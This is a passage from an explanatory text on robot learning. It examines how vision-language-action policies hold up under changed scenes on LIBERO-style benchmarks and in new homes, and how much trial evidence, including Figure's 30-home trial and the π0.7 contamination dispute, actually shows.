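The researchers first trained each policy on a mixture of real and simulated demonstrations. Then they let it practise in the simulator, with a reward for completing the task. During practice, they added an imitation loss on the real demonstrations so that the policy would not adapt to the simulator at the expense of its performance on the real robot. They used 20 to 50 real demonstrations and 1,000 simulated ones for each of four tabletop tasks: moving an object, pushing the cube named in an instruction, opening a drawer and closing a drawer.

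The team tested the method on OpenVLA and on π0.5, a VLA that produces continuous actions. When trained only on real demonstrations, OpenVLA succeeded in 9.1% of real-world trials on average and π0.5 in 26.7%. Adding simulated demonstrations raised these rates to 40.0% and 45.9%, and practice in the simulator raised them further to 64.0% and 66.1%.

The gains were uneven. For π0.5, success at opening the drawer rose from 10% to 65% when practice followed the mixed demonstrations, which is a large difference even with 20 trials per method. Success at pushing the cube rose only from 10.0% to 18.3% (6 to 11 successes in 60 trials), which could easily be chance. Shi and colleagues tested only one trained copy of each policy, so we can't tell from the experiment how much the results would vary between random seeds.

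Practice gives the policy more simulated experience as well as experience of its own mistakes, so only part of the overall gain may come from correcting the shift that the policy itself causes. The team also tried imitating successful rollouts from a policy that had already practised, and they report that this comparison supports the view that the interaction itself helps.

Simulation replaces one shift with another, because simulated images and physics differ from real ones. When Shi and colleagues removed the real demonstrations from both stages of training, π0.5 successfully moved the object in only 6.3% of real trials, compared with 81.3% for the full method. The simulator also handled only rigid objects, which excludes much of what a household robot has to pick up, such as clothes and dishcloths.

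## What happens when robot policies are tested under changed conditions?

In theory, a policy can fail badly when its surroundings change, but we need tests to learn how often current policies do. The cheapest way to run them is in a simulator, where engineers can move one cup or one camera, keep everything else the same, and repeat the rollout hundreds of times.

### LIBERO

Many published results come from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark from 2023 in which a robot arm handles objects on a tabletop. It has 40 tasks, such as putting cream cheese in a basket, each with 50 demonstrations. The tasks are divided into four suites called Spatial, Object, Goal and Long. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the test tasks are the same as the training tasks. A test scene has the same instruction, objects, background and goal as the training scenes for that task. Only the objects'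 starting positions differ, by amounts too small to notice.

LIBERO is therefore close to an i.i.d. test, and policies do about as well on it as the claim about well-engineered pipelines would predict. *MVG-WAM* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists ten recent policies with average scores between 96.9% and 99.1%. A full LIBERO test has 2,000 rollouts, for which Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 3 points, so the 2.2-point gap between the best and worst policies is smaller than the margin on a single score. A more precise score would still cover only these scenes.

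### Changing one factor at a time

Zhou and colleagues tested three VLAs on altered versions of the LIBERO tasks: OpenVLA, π0 and π0's successor, π0.5. They changed the objects' appearance, their positions, the wording of the instruction, the task itself or the background. Success rates fell from over 90% to as little as 0.0%. They dropped to near zero when objects moved or the task changed, while the effect of the other changes varied between policies and task suites. Even with objects in new positions, π0.5 still succeeded in 38% of rollouts on the Goal suite, where OpenVLA and π0 always failed. When the team moved the target step by step, OpenVLA and π0 stopped succeeding beyond 0.2 simulator distance units, and π0.5 beyond about 0.4.

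Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, built a larger set of 10,030 altered tasks covering seven kinds of change. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RoboSeed*, tested a newer VLA, ABot-M0, on the same tasks. ABot-M0 had been trained only on ordinary LIBERO demonstrations. The table gives success rates in per cent. OpenVLA-OFT is a version of OpenVLA that outputs continuous actions. Its second column shows results for a copy that Fei and colleagues trained on altered scenes.

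| What changed | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT, trained on altered scenes | ABot-M0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighting | 85.0 | 88.7 | 94.9 | 94.9 |
| Background textures | 81.4 | 93.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| Image noise | 79.0 | 75.8 | 89.3 | 90.2 |
| Wording of the instruction | 58.8 | 79.5 | 85.8 | 83.9 |
| Object layout | 68.9 | 74.2 | 77.6 | 79.1 |
| Camera viewpoint | 13.8 | 56.4 | 92.8 | 65.7 |
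| Robot's starting pose | 6.0 | 31.9 | 30.3 | 60.8 |
| All 10,030 tasks | 53.6 | 69.6 | 79.5 | 80.0 |

New lighting and textures only slightly reduced the success rates of the better policies. A new camera viewpoint or starting pose reduced them far more, although neither would confuse a person. Hardware explains part of the difference between policies. OpenVLA-OFT also uses a camera on the robot's wrist, whose view doesn't change when the main camera is moved. A version without the wrist camera succeeded in only 10.4% of the tasks with a new viewpoint.

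Fei and colleagues call such changes modest, but they move the camera up to twice as far away, or around the scene within cones of 15 to 75 degrees. The scores depend on choices like these, and tilting the camera by two degrees would have caused a much smaller drop.

ABot-M0 scored 96.75% on ordinary LIBERO and 80.03% on the altered tasks. The year before, OpenVLA-OFT scored 97.1% and 69.6%. The two models did about equally well on the ordinary benchmark, but the drop on altered tasks shrank from about 27 points to 17. Much of the improvement came on tasks that changed the robot's starting pose, where success nearly doubled, although ABot-M0 still failed about four in ten of them. Ma and colleagues tested one trained copy and ran each altered task once, so their results don't measure how much the score would vary between training runs.

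### Changes before and during a rollout

In all of these tests, the change is made before the robot starts and stays in place. In a home, people also move things while the robot is working. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), from the same university group as LIBERO-PRO, covers both cases. It has 22 static changes, such as a moved target, a misaligned camera or a fixed delay in the robot's control. It also has 20 runtime changes, which happen during the rollout, such as the target moving as the gripper approaches, a camera cutting out, or the robot losing the object it is carrying.

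The researchers tested 17 policies on eight tasks, two from each LIBERO suite. Twelve were VLAs, two came from training methods meant to make policies more robust, and three were world-action models, which learn to predict future camera images as well as actions. The policies succeeded in 63.8% to 98.5% of rollouts without any change, 33.9% to 71.2% under static changes, and 35.3% to 81.8% under runtime changes. The table gives average success rates, in per cent, for eight of the policies.

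| Policy | Type | No change | Static changes | Runtime changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | VLA | 64.6 | 33.9 | 36.4 |
| π0 | VLA | 63.8 | 38.6 | 35.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | VLA | 97.1 | 58.9 | 64.6 |
| π0.5 | VLA | 93.3 | 66.7 | 73.8 |
| MolmoAct2 | VLA | 97.2 | 71.2 | 76.9 |
| Cosmos Policy | World-action model | 97.5 | 70.8 | 72.2 |
| FastWAM | World-action model | 97.8 | 55.9 | 70.1 |
| LingBot-VA | World-action model | 98.5 | 68.7 | 81.8 |

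The paper describes its eight test tasks as held out, but they were held out only from its own training experiment. According to an appendix, the existing policies may have been trained on these tasks, which is likely because LIBERO supplies demonstrations for all 40 tasks. The results therefore show how well policies handle changed conditions in familiar tasks, not how well they handle new tasks.

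FastWAM scored 4.5 points higher than π0.5 without changes, but 3.7 points lower under runtime changes and 10.8 points lower under static ones. Most of the runtime gap comes from moving objects. When the target moved during the approach, π0.5 succeeded in 50.4% of rollouts and FastWAM in 20.7%. When the container or surface meant to receive the object moved, π0.5 succeeded in 76.9% and FastWAM in 17.3%. FastWAM did better when the camera moved or cut out. Under static changes, its main weakness was degraded images, such as blurred or noisy ones, on which it averaged under 10% and π0.5 about 92%. With only eight tasks, the 3.7-point gap might disappear if different tasks were chosen, but the differences on particular changes are too large for the choice of tasks alone to explain.

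Such reversals are exceptions. Across all 17 policies, the correlation between success without changes and success under runtime changes is about 0.94, which resembles the linear trends that Miller and colleagues found for image classifiers. But success without changes is again a poor way to rank the strong policies. Five policies in the table scored between 97.1% and 98.5% without changes and between 64.6% and 81.8% under runtime changes.

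One static change leaves the images unaltered but adds a fixed delay or changes how often the robot acts or replans. Under this change, 15 of the 17 policies succeeded in at most 5% of rollouts, including several that coped well with new textures and lighting. The other two, X-VLA and LingBot-VA, succeeded in 71.7% and 86.7%. Testing the policies on unfamiliar images would not have exposed this weakness, because it appears only when they run in closed loop.

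A policy's success rate under a static change is also a poor predictor of its success rate when the same kind of change happens at runtime. LingBot-VA succeeded in 56.7% of rollouts when the receiving container or surface was in a new place from the start, but in only 29.2% when it moved partway through. It succeeded in only 6.3% of rollouts when the camera was out of place throughout, but in 60.8% when the camera moved during the rollout.

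### Frozen and live camera images

A policy can respond to a runtime change only if it uses what its cameras record afterwards. The LIBERO-Pro2.0 researchers checked this in five policies by comparing live images with frozen ones. In the frozen condition, the policy kept receiving the last image from before the change, for an eighth of the number of decisions it would normally need for the whole task. The researchers also froze the images in rollouts without any change, and defined the feedback gain as

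G = (S₁,live − S₁,frozen) − (S₀,live − S₀,frozen)

where S₁ is the success rate with the change and S₀ the rate without it. G compares two differences, so a negative value does not mean that live images did harm. It means that they helped less after the change than they do in an ordinary rollout. The table gives success rates in per cent and G in percentage points.

| Policy and runtime change | Change, live | Change, frozen | No change, live | No change, frozen | G |
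|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, target moves | 5.4 | 0.0 | 97.1 | 45.6 | −46.1 |
| π0.5, target moves | 50.4 | 41.3 | 93.3 | 86.9 | +2.7 |
| π0.5, robot loses the object | 65.3 | 19.4 | 93.3 | 88.1 | +40.7 |
| π0.5, obstacle on the route | 21.1 | 41.3 | 93.3 | 85.6 | −27.8 |
| π0.5, camera moves | 16.3 | 38.8 | 93.3 | 85.6 | −30.2 |

Averaged over all runtime changes, G was negative for all five policies, from −4.1 points for π0.5 to −19.8 for OpenVLA-OFT. This average is hard to interpret. When the target moved, OpenVLA-OFT did slightly better with live images than with frozen ones, yet its G was −46.1. It nearly always failed after the change even with live images, so freezing them could lower its success rate by only 5.4 points, compared with 51.5 points in an ordinary rollout.

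After losing the object, π0.5 succeeded more than three times as often with live images as with frozen ones, so it must have used the live images to find the object again. When an obstacle was on its route, π0.5 did better with frozen images. So did Cosmos Policy, which succeeded in 50.0% of rollouts with frozen images and 9.0% with live ones. The obstacle always left another route open. Apparently the unfamiliar view disrupted these policies more than a short period without new images did.

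Using new images more often did not reliably improve success. On five difficult runtime changes, average success was 21.6% when the policies carried out a whole action chunk before using a new image, 24.1% when they carried out half a chunk, and 19.2% when they carried out an eighth. Slow reactions from chunking were therefore not the main reason for failure in these tests.

### Do the policies memorise?

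Zhou and colleagues also asked for the salad dressing after replacing the bottle with a can of alphabet soup, and the robot grasped the soup. When they removed the bottle altogether, the robot closed its gripper on air where the bottle usually stood. When they replaced the instruction with random letters, the robot moved almost exactly as before. They concluded that the policies' scores above 90% largely reflect rote memorisation of action sequences and scene layouts. LIBERO-Pro2.0 describes the same kinds of behaviour but states that these observations do not by themselves establish memorisation as the cause.

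The later paper's caution is justified because no demonstration contains a missing bottle or a garbled instruction, so the training data has no examples of the robot stopping in those cases. A policy could follow every sensible instruction correctly and still keep going when it receives a garbled one.

A policy may also learn to ignore the instruction if the training data make it unnecessary. If a certain arrangement of groceries always comes with the request for salad dressing, a policy can infer the task from the arrangement, which is a shortcut in the sense used earlier. Fei and colleagues found evidence of this in OpenVLA-OFT. With a blank instruction, the model did about as well as before on the Object suite, and its success dropped significantly only on the Long suite. When they kept the scene but asked for a different object in it, such as the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup,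 success fell almost to zero, and the robot tended to go for the original object.

But a policy that ignores the instruction is not necessarily replaying stored movements. When Fei and colleagues blacked out every camera, success fell to nearly zero, whereas a stored sequence would have run equally well without images. Freezing the images for part of an ordinary rollout roughly halved OpenVLA-OFT's success. In LIBERO-Pro2.0, π0.5 succeeded in about 73% of rollouts in which the target started in a new position, compared with 36% for OpenVLA-OFT and 9% for OpenVLA. These figures suggest that literal replay describes π0.5 poorly, though it may describe OpenVLA better.

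A decisive experiment would have to control the training data, which none of these tests of existing policies did. A team could train two sets of policies with the same design, the same number of demonstrations and several random seeds. The first set would train on scenes that each have one instruction and nearly fixed object positions, as in LIBERO. The second would train on scenes that each have several instructions, with object positions varied independently. The team would then test both sets on new combinations of familiar scenes, instructions and positions.

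If only the second set succeeded, the usual failures would come from training data in which the instruction and position hardly mattered. CoinRun policies similarly learned to find the coin once its position varied in training. If both sets did well on the combinations they had trained on but failed on new ones, memorisation would be the better explanation. The team should also move the target in small steps between two positions from the demonstrations and record where the gripper goes. A policy that locates the object would follow it, whereas one that had memorised paths would keep going to one of the two demonstrated positions.

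### Training on the changes

A team can also add altered scenes to the training data, which makes the altered test close to i.i.d. again and raises scores. Fei and colleagues trained OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 trajectories from altered scenes. Its success rate under new camera viewpoints was 92.8%, compared with 55.6% for a comparable version without this training. For new starting poses, the rate rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%.

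Learning to cope with one benchmark's camera changes did not help OpenVLA-OFT with another's. LIBERO-Pro2.0 compares a version of this policy trained on LIBERO-Plus data with one trained only on ordinary LIBERO demonstrations. Their average success rates were 59.2% and 59.3% under static changes, and about 10% and 14% under the static camera change. LIBERO-Plus moves only the main camera, whereas in LIBERO-Pro2.0 the affected cameras vary from case to case and the alignment between them may also be disturbed.

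LIBERO-Pro2.0 reports a similarly uneven result from its own training experiment, in which π0.5 was trained on 800 demonstrations with changes and 800 ordinary ones, then tested on eight tasks under ten of the paper's changes. Average success rose from 47.9% to 70.1%, but most of the gain came from obstacles, with which success rose from 19.8% to 96.3%. Success with a misaligned or moved camera rose only from 8.1% to 20.8%. The ordinary demonstrations covered all 40 LIBERO tasks, including the eight in the test, so the policy was applying what it had learned about these changes to tasks it already knew.

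In simulation, a policy whose training data covered the test conditions well did about as well in randomised scenes as in clean ones. The RoboTwin 2.0 benchmark has 50 simulated tasks for two-armed robots, with clean scenes and randomised ones that vary things like clutter, lighting and textures. *StarVLA-α* (Ye, Gao and colleagues, 2026) trained a VLA on 50 clean demonstrations per task, and it succeeded in 50.3% of rollouts in clean scenes. Adding 100 randomised demonstrations per task raised this to 78.5%, and adding 500 raised it to 88.2%. The policy trained on the most data also succeeded in 88.3% of rollouts in randomised scenes. The experiment increased the amount and variety of data together, so it can't separate their effects.

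For nine of the ten policies that Chen and colleagues compare, the scores in clean and randomised scenes are within two points of each other. FastWAM scores 91.9% in clean scenes and 91.8% in randomised ones, although the same design fell from 97.8% to 55.9% under LIBERO-Pro2.0's static changes. The gap between clean and randomised scenes may be small because the standard RoboTwin training set contains ten times as many randomised demonstrations as clean ones. Ma and colleagues, whose policies also trained on both, warn that their randomised scores do not show that policies trained only on clean scenes would generalise.

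Training on more varied data can lower a policy's success rate if the data come from the wrong source. Ye and colleagues trained one copy of their VLA on randomised RoboTwin scenes and then on a benchmark with a simulated humanoid robot. That copy succeeded in 33.3% of the humanoid's tasks, compared with 53.8% for a copy that skipped the RoboTwin training.

### What simulated changes leave out

An average over 20 or 22 changes gives each a similar weight, but a particular warehouse or kitchen has its own mix. π0.5 would do much better than FastWAM where people often move objects while the robot reaches for them. FastWAM might do slightly better where the lighting keeps changing and little else does, since it succeeded in 94.9% of rollouts with a lighting change, compared with 92.1% for π0.5. Engineers would have to know how often each change happens in a particular building, and how large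 it is, to predict success there.

Real changes also occur together. Fei and colleagues applied pairs of changes to OpenVLA-OFT and found that it consistently did worse than it would have if the two effects were independent. In LIBERO-Pro2.0, π0.5 succeeded in 65.3% of rollouts after losing the object and in 94.2% with a rephrased instruction. If the effects were independent, it would succeed in about 62% of rollouts with both changes, but it succeeded in only 17.5%.

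Some of the low scores under combined changes may reflect faulty scenes. Five policies succeeded in 87% to 99% of rollouts when an object had a new colour, and in 70% to 88% when the fit between object and container changed. With both changes, all five scored between 9% and 13%. It would be odd for five different designs to drop to nearly the same level because of a colour change that had little effect on its own. A policy that succeeded in one of the eight tasks and failed in the rest would score 12.5%, so the combined scenes may be impossible or badly built in most of the tasks. The researchers reviewed their scenes by hand in six rounds, but that review covered the single changes.

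The simulated changes also leave out much of the physics. LIBERO-Pro2.0 does not vary mass, friction or stiffness, so a heavy pan and an empty one behave alike. When the robot loses an object, the simulator places it somewhere within reach instead of letting it fall, so it never rolls off the table or breaks.

A policy that does well in simulation can still fail often on a physical robot. Ye and colleagues report average success rates of 33.6% for their VLA and 12.7% for π0.5 on 11 real tabletop tasks with one type of arm, although both models score above 96% on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark. The real tasks were different and probably harder, so the gap does not measure the effect of moving from simulation to a physical robot.

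## Can training in many homes make a new home an ordinary test case?

In the simulated benchmarks, some policies did almost as well in changed scenes as in ordinary ones after training on many scenes changed in the same way. A manufacturer of household robots can try the same approach by collecting demonstrations in hundreds of real homes. A customer's home may then be just another home of the same kind, even if everything in it is new to the robot. In that case, the i.i.d. assumption could hold for homes, although it fails for the robot's camera images.

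### Counting homes instead of images

Suppose homes are drawn from a distribution D, and let C(π, E) be the average cost of running policy π in home E, on a scale from 0 to 1. If a failed rollout has cost 1 and a successful one has cost 0, C(π, E) is the policy's failure rate in that home. The manufacturer wants to know C_D(π), the average of C(π, E) over homes drawn from D. C_D(π) has the same form as the expected loss L(h), with a home in place of an image.

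If each home counts as one example, successive camera frames from a home can be nearly identical without violating the i.i.d. assumption. The policy can also influence its own inputs, since C(π, E) already accounts for any bad situations its actions lead to. But the homes must be independent draws from the distribution that customers' homes come from.

The disadvantage is a much smaller sample. However many images a company records in 50 homes, it has only 50 examples of a home.

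### PAC-Bayes control

*PAC-Bayes Control* (Majumdar, Farid and Sonar, 2018) uses this correspondence to derive a guarantee for robots in new environments. It treats a policy as a model and an environment as an example, so theorems about new examples become theorems about new environments. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", because the guarantee holds with high probability and up to a margin.

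The method uses probability distributions over policies. Engineers fix a prior distribution, P₀, before they look at the training environments. Training then produces another distribution, P, and the robot picks its policy at random from P. In its usual form, the PAC-Bayes bound states that with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of N training environments,

C_D(P) ≤ C_S(P) + √( (KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/δ)) / 2N )

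Here C_D(P) is the expected cost in new environments and C_S(P) is the average cost in the N training environments. KL(P‖P₀), the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far training has moved P from the prior P₀. If the prior gives equal weight to M policies and training selects one of them, the divergence is ln M. The bound holds for any P that training produces, so computing it doesn't require a separate test set.

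With a million policies and 95% confidence, the margin is 57 percentage points for 30 training environments, 31 points for 100 and 10 points for 1,000. More demonstrations in the same 30 homes would not reduce the 57-point margin, because N is the number of environments. Majumdar and colleagues' algorithms choose P to minimize the training cost plus the margin, so they move P away from the prior only if this lowers the training cost by more than it widens the margin. The team applied the method to simulated obstacle avoidance and grasping, and to a small drone flying through different arrangements of obstacles.

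The guarantee covers a new environment only if it is another independent draw from the distribution that produced the training environments. Researchers who generate obstacle courses with a program can ensure this, but a company that collects data by visiting homes can't. If all its training homes are in California, the guarantee does not cover a flat in Tokyo. Homes recorded in summer don't represent the same homes in December, when it gets dark earlier and the beds have thicker duvets. Twenty flats in one new building may have the same fitted kitchen, so they may add little more information than a single flat.

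Customers may also differ from the people who let a company test robots in their homes. If the test homes are tidier and the policy does better in tidy homes, its success rate in testing will overstate how well it does for customers. This is a covariate shift, so the company could correct the estimate by reweighting the test results if it knew what share of its customers had tidy homes.

Even if the homes are i.i.d., the bound applies to the average over homes, but a customer usually has only one home. An average failure rate of 10% could mean that the robot fails one time in ten in every home, or that it always fails in one home out of ten.

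### How many training homes are enough?

The PAC-Bayes margin is too wide to be useful for a few dozen homes, so engineers have to find out by experiment how many homes a policy needs. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) varied the number of environments and trained policies on all the demonstrations for one, two, three or four objects in each. Extra objects improved performance when there were few environments. With 16 environments they made a negligible difference, even though using four objects per environment instead of one gave a policy about four times as many demonstrations.

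The researchers recommend collecting data in as many environments as possible, with a different object in each. They found that 32 environment-object pairs were generally enough for a policy to work in new environments with new objects. That is far fewer than the PAC-Bayes bound would require, but the number applies to the tasks they studied. A robot that has to walk around a bedroom and make the bed may need many more.

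Underspecification helps explain why demonstrations in new places help more than extra demonstrations in old ones. In the earlier red mug example, more demonstrations in the same kitchen would still fit the rule "reach left of the sink", but a demonstration in a second kitchen with the mug on the right would contradict it.

Physical Intelligence, an American robotics company, ran a larger experiment with π0.5, one of the VLAs in the simulated tests described earlier. The company trained the model on about 400 hours of data from mobile robots, together with data from other robots, images and text from the web, and spoken instructions (*π0.5*, 2025). It then sent robots into homes that were not in the training data, where they put dishes in the sink, made beds and cleared bedroom floors.

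To find out how much the newness of a home mattered, the company varied the number of environments in the mobile-robot data. It also trained a comparison model on all the other data plus data from the test homes. The performance gap between π0.5 and the comparison model shrank as the number of training environments grew, and after about 100 environments, π0.5 performed nearly as well.

This is the most direct evidence that a new home can become an ordinary test case. It shows that most of π0.5's remaining failures probably had causes other than the home being new. But it doesn't show that π0.5 works reliably in new homes, because the comparison model made mistakes too. The count of 100 also leaves out many other homes where the company had placed stationary robots. The training mixture included data from these robots, and performance was much worse without it. The table shows success rates,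 in per cent, for models trained without one of the data sources.

| Training data | Cleaning tasks | Moving named objects into a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 83 | 94 |
| Without web data | 82 | 74 |
| Without the data from other robots used to train π0 | 67 | 49 |
| Without stationary robots in other homes | 57 | 31 |

Leaving out a source reduces both the amount and the variety of the data, so the table doesn't separate their effects. The web data made almost no difference to the cleaning tasks but added 20 points to the drawer task, which involved kinds of object missing from the robot data. Visiting more homes is therefore not the only way to prepare a robot for new objects.

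Physical Intelligence calls the drawer task out-of-distribution and the cleaning tasks in-distribution, yet the full model did better on the drawer task. The labels describe how the objects relate to the training data, not how hard the task is, and putting a named object in a drawer is simpler than clearing a floor.

### Thirty homes in the Bay Area

Figure, a Californian company that builds humanoid robots, reported a larger trial in September 2026. Its chief executive, Adcock (2026), wrote that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and that its robot was doing tasks there "without any new training". The robot ran Helix 2.5, a model Figure had pretrained on Index, its own collection of recordings of human behaviour. Figure calls the trial zero-shot, meaning that the robot had learned the trial's three tasks from data collected in other places and with other objects.

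Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) describes the rules of the trial, which Figure fixed in advance. The robot had to put 13 to 15 scattered toys into a basket, with a limit of one minute per toy. It had to fold towels so that the four corners came within an inch of each other, with a limit of three minutes per towel. To make a bed, it had to move the pillows and both upper corners of the duvet into the top third of the bed and smooth the duvet out. Partly finished tasks earned no credit, and a trial counted as a failure if a person had to step in for safety. For each task, Figure used one fixed version of the model in all 30 homes and did not use trial results to choose it.

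Figure also tested policies with the same design and training data for the three tasks but no pretraining on Index. A post on a Korean PyTorch forum, *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026), reproduces the counts from the company's chart.

| Task | Without pretraining | With pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Folding four towels | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Tidying toys | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
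| Making a bed | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
| All three | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

Figure's text gives 9% for the overall result without pretraining, but 35 out of 420 is 8.3%. All these numbers come from the company, and Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that they have had no independent peer review. Adcock also posted a four-hour video of the robot at work. Showing all 420 trials in that time would leave only 34 seconds for each, so the video can show only some of them unless Figure sped it up.

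The 56% is not directly comparable with π0.5's 83% on cleaning tasks, because Physical Intelligence gave partial credit for unfinished tasks. It would have given a robot that put away 13 of 14 toys a score of 93%, while Figure would have counted the trial as a failure. If a robot succeeds with each toy independently 94% of the time, it puts away all 14 in about 42% of trials, so the success rate on the tidying task can be 40% even if the robot rarely fails with any one toy.

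The 56% success rate in new homes also doesn't show whether a new home is an ordinary test case for Helix 2.5. That depends on how well the same policy does in homes where it has trained. If it succeeded in 58% of trials there, a home being new would make little difference, but if it succeeded in 95%, newness would account for most of the failures in new homes. Figure compared the policy with one from its previous model, Helix 02, which had trained for the same task in the place where it was tested. Infobae reports that Helix 2.5 matched the older policy's success rate with half as much data for the task. But the two models also had different pretraining, because Helix 02 started from an existing vision-language model. Unlike Physical Intelligence's comparison, Figure's therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the home being new.

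The trial gives stronger evidence about pretraining, because nothing else differed between the two sets of policies. A gap of 48 points is far too large to be due to chance. Figure also pretrained four models on amounts of Index data spanning an eightfold range. It used the smaller runs to predict the largest one's error on held-out actions to within 0.54% of the total variation in error. This doesn't establish that success in homes will rise as predictably, because Huang and colleagues found that held-out error can rank policies almost in reverse when they differ in the amount of training data.

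### The margin of error for 420 trials

If the 420 trials were independent, the 56% success rate would have a margin of about ±5 points. This uses the normal approximation, 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), which gives a narrower margin than Hoeffding's inequality. But trials in the same home aren't independent, because they share its lighting, floors and furniture. A robot that can't get around a bed because the room is narrow will probably fail at that bed every time.

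Statisticians account for such similarities with the design effect, the factor by which grouping increases the variance of an average. Suppose each home has m trials, and any two trials in the same home have correlation ρ. A single trial has variance p(1 − p).

1. The variance of the number of successes in a home is the sum of m variances and m(m − 1) covariances. Each covariance equals ρp(1 − p).
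2. The total is mp(1 − p) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].
3. For independent trials it would be mp(1 − p), so the design effect is 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Figure reports its counts by task but not by home, so this estimate uses an assumed 14 trials per home and an assumed correlation of 0.2 between trials in the same home. The design effect is then 1 + 13 × 0.2 = 3.6. The 420 trials provide as much information as about 117 independent ones, and the margin of error grows by a factor of √3.6, to about ±9 points. The true success rate in homes of this kind could then be from about 47% to 65%.

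A correlation of 0.2 means that success rates in individual homes have a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points. If every home were equally difficult, the correlation would be zero and the margin would stay at ±5 points. If the robot always succeeded in some homes and always failed in the others, the correlation would be 1. The 420 trials would then give no more information than 30 independent trials, and the margin would be ±18 points.

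The next table shows how the margin depends on the number of homes if the success rate is 56% and the correlation is 0.2.

| Homes | Trials per home | Total trials | Equivalent independent trials | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 14 | 420 | 117 | ±9.0 points |
| 30 | 28 | 840 | 131 | ±8.5 points |
| 60 | 7 | 420 | 191 | ±7.0 points |
| 420 | 1 | 420 | 420 | ±4.7 points |

Doubling the number of trials in the same 30 homes barely helps. Even with unlimited trials there, the margin of error would not fall below about ±8 points. Spreading the original 420 trials over 60 homes would bring it below that, though renting more homes and moving the robot between them costs money. If a company published results for each home, readers could estimate the correlation instead of assuming it.

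These margins are also valid only if the homes tested are a random sample of future customers' homes. Thirty rented homes in the Bay Area may be barer or more spacious than those, and a wider margin does not correct for that. The robot worked on the sofas and beds it found in each home, but Figure supplied the toys, towels and bedding. If the company took the same towels from home to home, trials in different homes were not independent either. A customer's own towels would come from a different distribution.

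### What counts as new to a very large training set?

Figure had an AI model check that the test objects were absent from the data used to teach the three tasks, and people then reviewed the results. As Infobae describes it, this check did not cover Index. For the pretraining data, Figure says only that no test task made up more than 1.90% of it.

That is a small share of a very large collection. Леви writes in *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*, a newspaper column on the trial, that people record everyday activities for Index with a phone app and wearable cameras, adding about 35 minutes of video every second. At that rate, Index grows by 50,400 hours a day, 1.90% of which is about 960 hours. The limit therefore leaves room for a huge number of examples of people making beds. These don't invalidate the trial, since learning from them is the purpose of pretraining, but they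 make it less clear how new the tasks and objects were to the model.

This question became a dispute over π0.7, Physical Intelligence's next major model, presented in April 2026. *π0.7* (2026) by Ai, Amin and colleagues describes a VLA with about five billion parameters. Its training data include good and bad demonstrations, earlier policies' rollouts, videos of people and material from the web. The training instructions also state how fast and how well each recording carries out its task, so the model can learn from poor recordings without learning to perform the task badly. Some instructions also include an image of what the scene should look like a few seconds later.

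Ai and colleagues tested the model in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data. They gave it sequences of three to six instructions in 14 scenarios, and it followed them significantly more often than π0.5 and the intermediate model, π0.6. Six rooms are a very small sample by the standard of the previous calculation, but the paper's more ambitious claim is about new tasks.

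In the best-known test, the robot had to load a sweet potato into an air fryer. The robot data contained no episodes of this task. The model failed when it received only the overall instruction, but it could do the task when a person guided it with steps such as "open the air fryer". The team then used the coaching sessions to train a second policy to give these instructions, and on five tasks the resulting system performed about as well as it had with live coaching. Ai and colleagues interpret this as compositional generalisation, the ability to combine familiar skills in new ways.

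The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* questions how new the task was. Physical Intelligence's team had searched the training data and found two episodes of a robot closing an air fryer, as well as material from DROID, a public collection of robot recordings. In the DROID clip shown in the company's demonstration video, a robot arm opens an air fryer's drawer and puts a bottle inside. The Decoder considers this structurally very close to loading a sweet potato, and compares the problem to language models being trained on the questions used to test them.

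Physical Intelligence replies that these episodes are quite different from what its mobile robot did. The paper concedes that with such a large and varied dataset, it is hard to tell which tasks are truly unseen, because related skills may appear under other labels or as part of other tasks. Ai and colleagues accept that the model may be "remixing" behaviours from its training data, but argue that this is what compositional generalisation is. In their view, it makes little practical difference whether a behaviour is entirely new or a new combination of familiar parts.

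The argument is convincing if the goal is only to load an air fryer, but weaker if the goal is to predict which other tasks the robot can do. The demonstration doesn't show whether the robot succeeded because of the DROID clip or by combining general skills such as opening drawers and placing objects. In the first case, it may fail with an appliance unlike anything in the data, while in the second, that appliance should be no harder than the air fryer.

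Retraining the model without the air-fryer recordings would help separate them. In a broader experiment of this kind, Ai and colleagues removed the 20% of the robot data with the most varied tasks and retrained the model. It did much worse on short unseen tasks than a copy trained without a random 20%. Both copies had the same amount of data, so the variety must have mattered. The experiment doesn't show whether the variety helped by teaching general skills or by including close matches to the test tasks.

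Tests that contradict the training data are more informative, because a policy that repeats what it has learned will fail them. In the company's data, robots clearing up put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub. Ai and colleagues asked for the reverse, and π0.7 did this significantly more often than the earlier models. They also asked it to move food from a microwave to a fridge, although the recordings only showed the opposite. For this task, it needed images of the intended result, generated by a separate model trained on a large amount of web data. The individual movements were familiar, but these results are hard to explain as recall of whole tasks.

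Success rates still fell on new tasks. Ai and colleagues report that π0.7 often succeeds in more than 90% of attempts at tasks it has trained on, and in 60% to 80% when the task, or the combination of task and robot, is new. Even if the company had tested those tasks in a thousand randomly chosen homes, the 60% to 80% would describe only those tasks. A company can list the homes in its market and visit a random sample, but it has no list of everything people will ask a robot to do, so its researchers have to choose the test tasks themselves.

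## How much testing would show that a robot is reliable?

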